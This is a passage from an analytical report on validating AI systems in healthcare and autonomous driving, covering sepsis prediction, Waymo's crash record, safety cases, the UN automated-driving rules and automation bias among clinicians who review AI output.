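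Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But sepsis was rare, occurring in 1.8% to 6.4% of the encounters analysed. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of alarms were correct.

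The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases also varied, from a score of 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. The 60% is measured over whole hospital stays. When the researchers tested whether each score at Michigan predicted sepsis within the next four hours, sensitivity fell to 25%, and staff would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one true case.

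The researchers also had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the scores at that stage. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that reads only the headline AUC could easily overlook them.

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the second version, which is better, while more than 100 still used the first.

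### Three yardsticks for driving

A retinopathy test can be compared with a reference diagnosis, but no equivalent reference shows what a car should have done on every street. Companies and regulators therefore measure the reliability of autonomous vehicles in three ways.

The first is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo, the robotaxi company, uses it to decide whether to release a new version of its system. The company divides the risk into separate hazards, sets acceptance criteria for them and checks the evidence against those criteria. This approach can cover dangers that human drivers do not pose, such as a software fault that affects every car in a fleet at once. However, "unreasonable" has no numerical definition, so much depends on who sets the criteria.

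Another standard is being safer than the average human driver. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel et al., 2019), written by employees of eleven companies including BMW, Volkswagen and Intel, calls this a "positive risk balance". It can be measured from crash records, but it covers only total risk. A system could meet the standard by preventing many collisions between cars while hitting more cyclists than human drivers do. The average also includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones, so a system could meet the standard and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

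The strictest comparison is with a competent and careful human driver, the standard that the UN regulations on automated driving use. Suppose a city's drivers have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, and 60 of them happen in the tenth of that distance driven by people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The other drivers have 40 crashes over the remaining nine tenths, or about 44 over the full distance at the same rate. An automated system with 50 crashes over the full distance would be twice as safe as the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

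No agency counts the miles that careful people drive, so the careful-driver standard needs interpretation. On 31 May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed an explanatory text, which the UN Economic Commission for Europe lists under *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking national differences into account. They could use a reference driver, which might be a computer model with a fixed reaction time and braking force that engineers place in the same situation as the automated car. Or they could use a behaviour-based approach, which might specify what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside a stopped school bus.

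The proposal sensibly requires manufacturers to disclose their method. But two manufacturers could both report meeting the standard using different methods, even though the same car could pass under one method and fail under the other.

### How many miles without a failure

The obvious way to compare a car with a human driver is to let it drive and count the deaths. A short calculation shows how far it would have to go. Suppose that a car has a fatal crash with probability R on each mile, independently of every other mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − R)^n, which is very close to e^(−Rn) when R is small. To conclude with confidence C that the true rate is below R, this probability must be no greater than 1 − C. Setting the two equal gives

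e^(−Rn) = 1 − C

and taking logarithms gives the required distance:

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing that by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

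The requirement of 275 million miles without a death has changed little. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human fatal crash rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, which would require 214 to 272 million miles without a death. A single death during the test raises the requirement from 275 to about 435 million miles. Even a car twice as safe as a human driver would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require nearly 100 deaths, which at the human rate would take almost 9 billion miles.

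The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant. If the company changes the software or moves to a new city, the earlier miles are weaker evidence of how safe the system is now. Similarly, miles driven on quiet, familiar roads are poor evidence of how safe the system is on busy ones.

The same reasoning applies to medicine. IDx-DR detected all 16 patients in the trial who had proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but software that missed 17% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of detecting all 16. A record without failures is weak evidence against a given failure rate unless it covers enough cases that a failure would be likely at that rate.

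Because deaths are rare, researchers usually compare less severe crashes, which happen often enough to count. These comparisons can measure injury rates, but they can only suggest what the death rate will be.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

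| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals follow from the number of Waymo crashes in each row (3, 183 and 80) if the human benchmark is treated as exact. The top row is the least certain because it has only three crashes. Waymo does not report deaths separately and accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare death rates meaningfully. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it combines many software versions, and the national death rate does not describe the city streets where these cars drive.

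The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of traffic. Waymo leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense areas. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of them are not reported to the police. Even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74%.

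The improvement varies by crash type. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, from an expected 404 to 15, while rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. An automated driver can look in every direction at an intersection, but it has less control over a person who follows too closely. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues had already found a 96% reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025).

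The obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing itself. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Until June 2025, companies had to report even minor contacts to NHTSA, whereas human drivers rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. To make the reports comparable, they read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 22%, including doubtful cases.

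Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). This 81% reduction is almost the same as Waymo's own figure, even though the researchers did not adjust for unreported human crashes. The agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's choice of benchmark explains the result. But the study is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is also subjective.

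Teoh and colleagues also found that the crash rate was only 35% lower than for human drivers in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. For crashes with cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, but it was based on three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 is too wide to show an improvement or a deterioration. Waymo's larger and more recent dataset shows 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

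Another bias comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes had nobody inside, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not a car has passengers, and crashes with airbag deployment are down by 82% as well. Having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit for a city, but Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

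Newer cars are also safer than older ones, whoever drives them. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

The results apply only to the conditions in which Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The five cities also have little snow. The results do not carry over to other companies either, and most of those do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Its results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but this method cannot show whether a company's cars crash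 more or less often than human drivers do.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the same city streets, but it does not establish that they match a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues state that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a system "safe", because the human figure includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo would also like to compare its cars with unimpaired drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel. The comparison with a careful driver therefore has to be made in individual situations.

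### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car without passengers struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles per hour. It braked but hit her with its front right corner, and she reported minor injuries.

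Waymo's defence is that its car braked faster than an attentive human would have. This reference-driver argument compares the car with a careful person driving in the same place at the same speed. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious before it braked, given that it was close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

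A rough calculation shows why the starting point matters. Assume that both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, that the computer reacts in 0.2 seconds and that an alert human reacts in 1 second. The distances needed to stop are then:

| Driver and speed | Distance while reacting | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer at 17 mph | 1.5 m | 4.1 m | 5.6 m |
| Human at 17 mph | 7.6 m | 4.1 m | 11.7 m |
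| Human at 10 mph | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 5.9 m |

At the same speed, the computer stops in less than half the distance a human needs. But a human who had slowed to 10 miles per hour because of the school would stop in almost the same distance as the computer at 17, so the computer's faster reactions would roughly offset its higher speed. If the computer had also slowed to 10, it would have needed only 2.3 metres to stop.

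The car's speed of 17 mph was legal but may still have been too fast. The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at that speed. A careful driver would probably not treat the street as much safer just after the sign than just before it.

The two agencies also describe the scene differently. NHTSA, which opened its investigation five days after the collision, wrote that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later wrote, based on video, that she had left a vehicle in a queue at a stop sign. A queue of cars outside a school in the morning is a fairly clear warning that a child may get out. That strengthens the case for slowing down, though the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

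The crash statistics cannot be used to answer this question, because the collision adds only one to Waymo's 183 injury crashes and leaves the 82% reduction unchanged. The car may well pass under a reference-driver approach that starts the comparison when the car is already travelling at 17 miles per hour, but it may fail under a behaviour-based approach that expects drivers to slow down beside a school queue. The UK's proposal would allow either approach, so regulators who adopt it should at least require manufacturers to state how long before the collision the comparison begins.

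### Repeatable results and repeatable tests

Reliability also requires a system to give the same answer to the same problem. The researchers who tested IDx-DR could study one locked version of the software. A general-purpose AI model, which answers questions on almost any subject, can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

Suppose a general-purpose model reads 95 of 100 scans correctly when it reads each scan once. If it always fails on the same five scans, it will read the other 95 correctly all five times when it reads every scan five times. But if each reading has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the model will be right all five times on only about 77 scans. Testing each scan once cannot distinguish the two cases, so a hospital should run such a model several times on each test scan before relying on it to interpret images.

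Repeatability matters for regulators' own tests too. On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began work on the first federal performance requirements for automated driving systems. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency expects this work to lead to one or more safety standards, which by law must be practicable and stated in objective terms. A standard would therefore have to specify something like the position of the parked cars, when a dummy child appears and the highest acceptable impact speed, rather than simply require a car to be "careful near schools".

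The rulemaking's entry on the Office of Management and Budget website describes a plan to identify the behaviours that an automated driver must master, test them repeatably and choose metrics that predict and track safety. According to the entry, there is no uniform way to assess these vehicles, and companies face laws that differ from state to state. The work is at an early stage, and the first request for public comment is scheduled for October 2026.

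Objective tests would let regulators compare companies that do not publish their mileage and examine a new system before it has driven millions of miles. But engineers can tune a car to a known test. The car might brake perfectly for a dummy that steps out from behind a parked van and still approach a real school queue too fast. NHTSA could reduce this risk by varying the scenarios within published limits, so that companies know what their cars must be able to do but not the exact situations they will face.

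## The safety case and the management system behind it

Even a varied set of tests covers only a small part of what a car will meet on the road. Suppose an engineer describes an encounter with a cyclist at night by ten features, such as the rider's speed, clothing and lights, and allows five values for each. That makes 5^10, or nearly 9.8 million, combinations. Running one combination a minute on a test track, day and night, would take more than 18 years and would still miss anything the engineer had not thought of. Regulators therefore ask the company for test scores and an argument for why its tests justify confidence in situations it did not test.

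Some requirements need no safety argument. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of the UN rule on automated lane keeping, which specifies a following distance, so a car either passes or fails each test. General requirements have no metric, so the company has to persuade the authority with reasoning and quantified evidence. Carmakers used to make their case by collecting the documents that technical standards require. According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), that is no longer enough once the system drives by itself.

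### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim, including the conditions under which the claim holds. Sub-claims divide the claim into statements that somebody can check. The argument is the reasoning from the sub-claims to the claim, and the evidence for each sub-claim consists of test results, analyses or records.

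A good safety case also lists known doubts, called defeaters, about its claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for a claim that may still be true.

Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for goals, strategies and evidence. The diagram makes a missing step in the argument easier to spot, but *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough.

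### A small case: cyclists at night

Take a robotaxi company that claims the following: "In the dark, on the streets where it operates and at up to 50 kilometres per hour, the car detects cyclists and yields to them at least as well as a competent and careful driver." A much simplified case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects a cyclist at least 40 metres away | Error rates on recorded night drives | Most recordings are from dry summer nights |
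| It yields once it has detected the cyclist | Simulated and track encounters | Simulated cyclists never wobble |
| It can still stop if one part fails | Tests in which engineers disable one part at a time | Water could disable two parts at once |
| It notices when it cannot see well enough, and slows or stops | Tests with fog, glare and dirty sensors | Dirt may build up too slowly to trigger a warning |

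The argument is that the car can fail to yield in only four ways: it detects the cyclist too late, makes the wrong decision, cannot carry the decision out, or is in conditions it cannot handle. An assessor can challenge this claim without disputing any test result, for example by pointing out that a cyclist who falls off the kerb five metres ahead does not fit neatly under any of the four. The company would then have to add a sub-claim or show that a careful driver could not have avoided the collision either.

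The safety case also has to justify the figure of 40 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it travels about 7 metres before braking and 16 while braking. It therefore stops in about 23 metres, which leaves a margin of 17. On a wet road, where it might brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 31 metres to stop and the margin shrinks to 9.

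The usual evidence for the first sub-claim is how often the car misses real objects and how often it detects objects that do not exist. A draft of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, required at least these two rates for claims about perception, according to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). False detections of cyclists matter because they make the car brake needlessly in front of other traffic.

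Suppose the company has recorded 3,000 independent encounters, and the car detected every cyclist at 40 metres or more. The formula for failure-free miles then supports a late-detection rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a fleet that meets 10,000 cyclists a night could still detect as many as ten of them late every night. The company must therefore also show that the margin nearly always leaves the car room to stop after a late detection.

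A video of the car hitting a dummy in dark clothing would rebut the main claim. The lack of wet-road recordings only undercuts it, since the car may cope well with rain. The company could respond by recording more drives in winter. It could also exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, which would make the claim narrower and easier to defend but limit where and when the car can drive.

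### Faults, blind spots and the whole argument

Three technical standards cover different parts of a safety case. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, such as a broken camera cable or a brake controller that crashes. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. A higher rating requires stricter development work. A robotaxi has no driver, so engineers cannot use a driver's skill to lower the rating. ISO 26262 requires a safety case argument, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes, but only for the faults in its scope.

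ISO 21448 covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault. A camera that cannot distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, or a cyclist's lamp from the headlights behind it, may be working as designed. In the cyclist example, ISO 26262 applies mainly to the sub-claim about failed parts, while ISO 21448 applies mainly to the sub-claims about detection, yielding and poor visibility.

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard that covers the safety case as a whole. It does not prescribe particular tests, but it lists many topics that the case should consider. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that under UL 4600, "safe" means having an acceptable risk as the safety case defines it, so the company that writes the case also decides what counts as safe. A regulator that wants a common minimum has to set it separately.

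### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Their technical requirements are largely the same, while their legal effects differ. Both use the careful-driver yardstick and require the system to be free of unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and the industry comments on the January draft describe the main duties of a manufacturer:

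- It must run a safety management system, which means audited processes for finding and controlling risk from development until after the cars are in use. If a supplier changes the coating on a camera lens, for example, these processes should make somebody ask whether the car still detects cyclists at 40 metres.
- It must show that its tests are credible. Manufacturers combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and have to demonstrate that simulated results can stand in for real ones. For the cyclist case, they might repeat some simulated encounters on a track and compare the braking distances.
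- It must submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. The authority assesses it and may run tests of its own to confirm the results.
- It must fit a data recorder. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists events such as activation, leaving the operational design domain and fallback responses, along with sensor data from collisions.
- It must monitor the cars in service, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities.

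A proposed amendment to the draft required camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a collision like the one in Santa Monica, with the car travelling at 17 miles per hour, the images would cover the last 53 metres of its approach. Investigators could use them to judge whether the car should have slowed down before the child appeared.

The rules also set requirements for driving behaviour, most of them qualitative. For example, Sidley quotes a draft requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on the management system, safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria (UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This approach lets the same rules apply to a motorway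 system and an urban robotaxi, but it also means that two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same car.

### When and where the rules apply

The June vote established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 at UN level, but the regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country writes it into national law. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, which began a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) estimated a wait of roughly one month, which was too short.

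Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's approvals. An authority in one country audits the company and assesses the safety case, and other countries that apply the regulation accept the result. The EU and Japan use this system, called type approval. Some members of the agreement work differently, such as Australia, which does not issue type approvals.

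Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes countries without type approval, such as the United States. Each member is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text. A member that concludes it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the global text. Sidley considers it almost certain that the US will not adopt the text as law, though the text could still influence American regulators and companies.

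An accompanying guidance document should make assessments more consistent. It pairs the text of the rules with explanations and examples, including advice on how to structure a safety case and when to run confirmatory tests. It creates no new obligations. The World Forum had a version to consider in November 2026 and may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Regulation 185 could take effect about two months before governments agree on how to interpret it.

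Governments are already working on corrections to Regulation 185. In October 2026, the United Kingdom identified requirements that have no specific assessment and assessments that have no corresponding requirement (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)). An authority could overlook a requirement that has no assessment, or each authority could invent its own check. The European Commission has proposed adding a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The drafting group expects to complete its amendments by January 2029.

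### The medical counterpart

Medical device manufacturers submit much of the same information in a different form, and they rarely call it a safety case. The central standard is ISO 14971, on risk management. Under it, the provider of breast-screening software identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, reduces the risks, checks that the measures work, and records the results in a risk management file. One entry might cover a tumour that the software misses in dense breast tissue, with delayed treatment as the harm.

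ISO 14971 ranks safer design above protective features, and both above warnings, so a better algorithm for dense tissue is preferable to a warning in the manual. The standard leaves the manufacturer to set the criteria for acceptable risk, much as UL 4600 leaves them to whoever writes the safety case.

Other standards cover further parts of the file. IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle and requires more extensive records for software whose failure could cause more serious injury. IEC 62366-1 covers usability. To apply it, the provider might watch radiologists use the screen and find that some mistake a flag on the left breast for one on the right. EU device law also requires a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer uses clinical data to show that the device works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

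The FDA has asked for explicit safety arguments for one type of device, the infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's body. The agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps from 2005 to 2009. In 2010 it proposed that manufacturers submit an assurance case, a broader term for the same kind of structured argument, and its final guidance in 2014 kept the recommendation. The format suits pumps because an overdose can result from a combination of software, alarms, batteries and nurses' keystrokes, which a list of separate hazards may not reveal. It also suits software that reads scans, whose errors a tired radiologist is supposed to catch, but the FDA did not turn its request into a general rule for medical software.

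An assessor therefore sees rather different things in the two fields:

| | Driverless car under the UN rules | Scan reader under EU device law |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety document | Safety case, organised by claim | Risk management file, organised by hazard |
| Company processes | Audited safety management system | Audited quality management system |
| Evidence of performance | Simulation, track tests and road tests | Clinical evaluation |
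| Evidence about users | Safety of interactions with the driving system | Usability studies |
| After release | Monitoring and reports of safety-relevant events | Post-market surveillance and incident reports |

Medical assessors can often see measured sensitivity and specificity, but may have to work out from many entries why the manufacturer believes it has found all the important hazards. A safety case should state that reasoning, which makes it easier to challenge.

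### Arguing towards a fixed conclusion

A company writes a safety case to get its product approved, so it knows the conclusion before it begins. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, calls this motivated reasoning, because the developer may set out to demonstrate safety instead of assessing it impartially. This happened with a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

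One remedy is to make the search for problems part of building the safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) advocates a systematic and documented search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes basing the argument on hazard analyses, because engineers carry these out to find dangers rather than rule them out. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that Waymo has a procedure for checking the credibility of its own safety case. These methods help honest engineers notice their mistakes, but the company still decides which doubts are serious.

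Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants safety cases to be independently assessed because it fears they would otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". The January draft of the UN rules required an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and autonomous vehicle developers, wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation. That is reasonable where an approval authority will read the safety case afterwards. In the US, no authority approves the car before sale, so an internal reviewer might be the last person to examine the safety case, which makes the argument for an outside reviewer stronger.

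### Who can read the case, and who may

The Alliance also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the UN rules envisage, and that the draft does not specify auditors' qualifications, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal. It concludes that American regulators should audit documents and concentrate on cars already in use, instead of reviewing each case before release. The shortage of experts is a real problem, but it does not clearly support that conclusion, because auditors would need the same expertise to understand a safety case after a crash.

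Some companies use a single AI model for the entire task, from camera image to driving decision, which may make the assessor's job harder. Japan has warned that such end-to-end systems offer limited insight into how they reach decisions, and that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce. They are also hard to fit into the cyclist case above, because they may have no separate detection step whose errors an assessor could count. The company might have to replace the sub-claims about detecting and yielding with one about the car's overall behaviour, which would take far more test encounters to support.

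Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. A safety case reveals design choices, test methods and known weaknesses, so the Alliance asks that every reviewer sign a confidentiality agreement and that the public get a redacted version. It also wants to prevent internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court. Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to leave doubts out of the file, but if they could withhold the file entirely, neither the public nor an injured cyclist could find out which doubts they had accepted. A redacted summary that listed the main claims, the test results and the unresolved doubts would be a workable compromise.

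### Checking the argument against the road

Safety performance indicators are measurements from cars in service that show whether the assumptions in a safety case still hold. They depend less on the assessor's judgement. If, for example, the cyclist case predicts fewer than 10 late detections per 10,000 encounters and the fleet records 25, the company has to reopen that sub-claim, even if no cyclist has been hurt.

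Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, since they record harm that has already happened. Leading indicators, such as near misses, give earlier warning, but only if they predict crashes. The European Commission tested two candidate indicators on American driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. Both results are promising, but the data came from human drivers. An automated car might react faster and so follow closely without the same danger, or it might crash in situations that neither measure captures.

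### The withdrawal of AV STEP

On 15 January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary US federal programme for manufacturers, developers and fleet operators. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), participants would have accepted reporting and public disclosure in return for possible exemptions from federal vehicle standards. Independent assessors were essential to the plan.

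NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, because it expected few companies to take part. The Alliance had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters had also raised concerns about the independent assessors, but NHTSA never tried using them. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence against a voluntary scheme with weak incentives than against outside assessment.

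NHTSA is now updating its voluntary guidance instead, which may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. Public comment is open until 31 July 2027. The guidance may help companies write better safety cases, but it will not require them to write one or show it to an outsider.

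## Clinicians who review what the AI recommends

Risk management files for medical software often list a clinician's review as one of the safeguards. Many experiments have tested this safeguard. Clinicians who use AI usually do better than those who work without it, but they overlook many of its mistakes and reject some of its correct advice. In several trials, they did worse than the software alone.

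### From the output to the record

Review has five steps, and each of them can fail:

| Step | What the clinician needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The software produces an output | A result she can interpret | The score has no stated meaning |
| She looks at it | Time | She signs a batch of results unopened |
| She compares it with other evidence | The scan, the patient's history and the skill to read them | She sees only the software's summary |
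| She accepts or overrides it | Authority | Accepting takes one click, overriding takes a written report |
| The hospital records her choice | A place to enter her own opinion | The record shows that she agreed, but not whether she looked |

Comparing the AI's output with other evidence matters most, because a reviewer who has nothing but the output can only guess whether it is right. A radiologist can check the output against the scan, but a family doctor who asks a chatbot about a rare blood disease because she knows little about it may be unable to judge the answer.

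Hospitals tend to keep poor records of how clinicians review AI output. If a hospital stores only the final report, it cannot distinguish a radiologist who read the scan and agreed with the AI from one who accepted its output without checking. To find out whether review works, the hospital needs to record the radiologist's opinion before she saw the output, the output itself, her final decision and, eventually, the true diagnosis.

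### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician reviews every output. She catches half of the errors but also overrides 2% of the correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 50 errors, and 25 remain after her review. She also turns 19 of the 950 correct outputs into wrong ones, so the total is 44 wrong results, slightly fewer than the 50 without her. If she catches only a fifth of the errors, 40 remain and the total rises to 59, so the hospital would do better with no review.

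In general, let e be the system's error rate, d the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Then

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, so that ed > (1 − e)w. The break-even condition is therefore

d / w = (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must correct errors at more than 19 times the rate at which she spoils correct outputs. The condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. If she always overrides 2% of correct outputs, she needs the following catch rates to break even:

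| System's error rate | Share of errors she must catch |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | Impossible |

Some medical software already has error rates this low. In a trial of AI support for pathologists who examine lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. To avoid lowering its accuracy, a reviewer of that model would have to correct errors at about 43 times the rate at which she spoils correct outputs. In 477 readings, pathologists using the software replaced a wrong unaided diagnosis with a correct one, but this gain came more from the software correcting their errors than from the reverse.

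The formula counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. Suppose every error the radiologist catches is a cancer the AI missed, every wrong override is a needless recall, and missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a needless recall. The required ratio at a 5% error rate then falls from 19 to 1.9, and a radiologist who overrides 2% of correct outputs needs to catch only 3.8% of the errors. A hospital can therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who increases the total number of errors, but it should be able to say which errors she prevents.

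### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested how far radiologists defer to a mammography system. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested for how suspicious the image looked. In fact the researchers had chosen the categories. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The results appear in the evidence that Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews:

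| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment did not measure how often this happens in a clinic, where suggestions are wrong much less than 30% of the time and a patient's health depends on the answer. But rarer errors could make radiologists more trusting, so the rate in clinics may not be lower.

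Experience gave more protection in a smaller experiment on brain scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated scans on which the software had falsely marked an aneurysm. The inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experts are immune to automation bias, especially given the mammography result.

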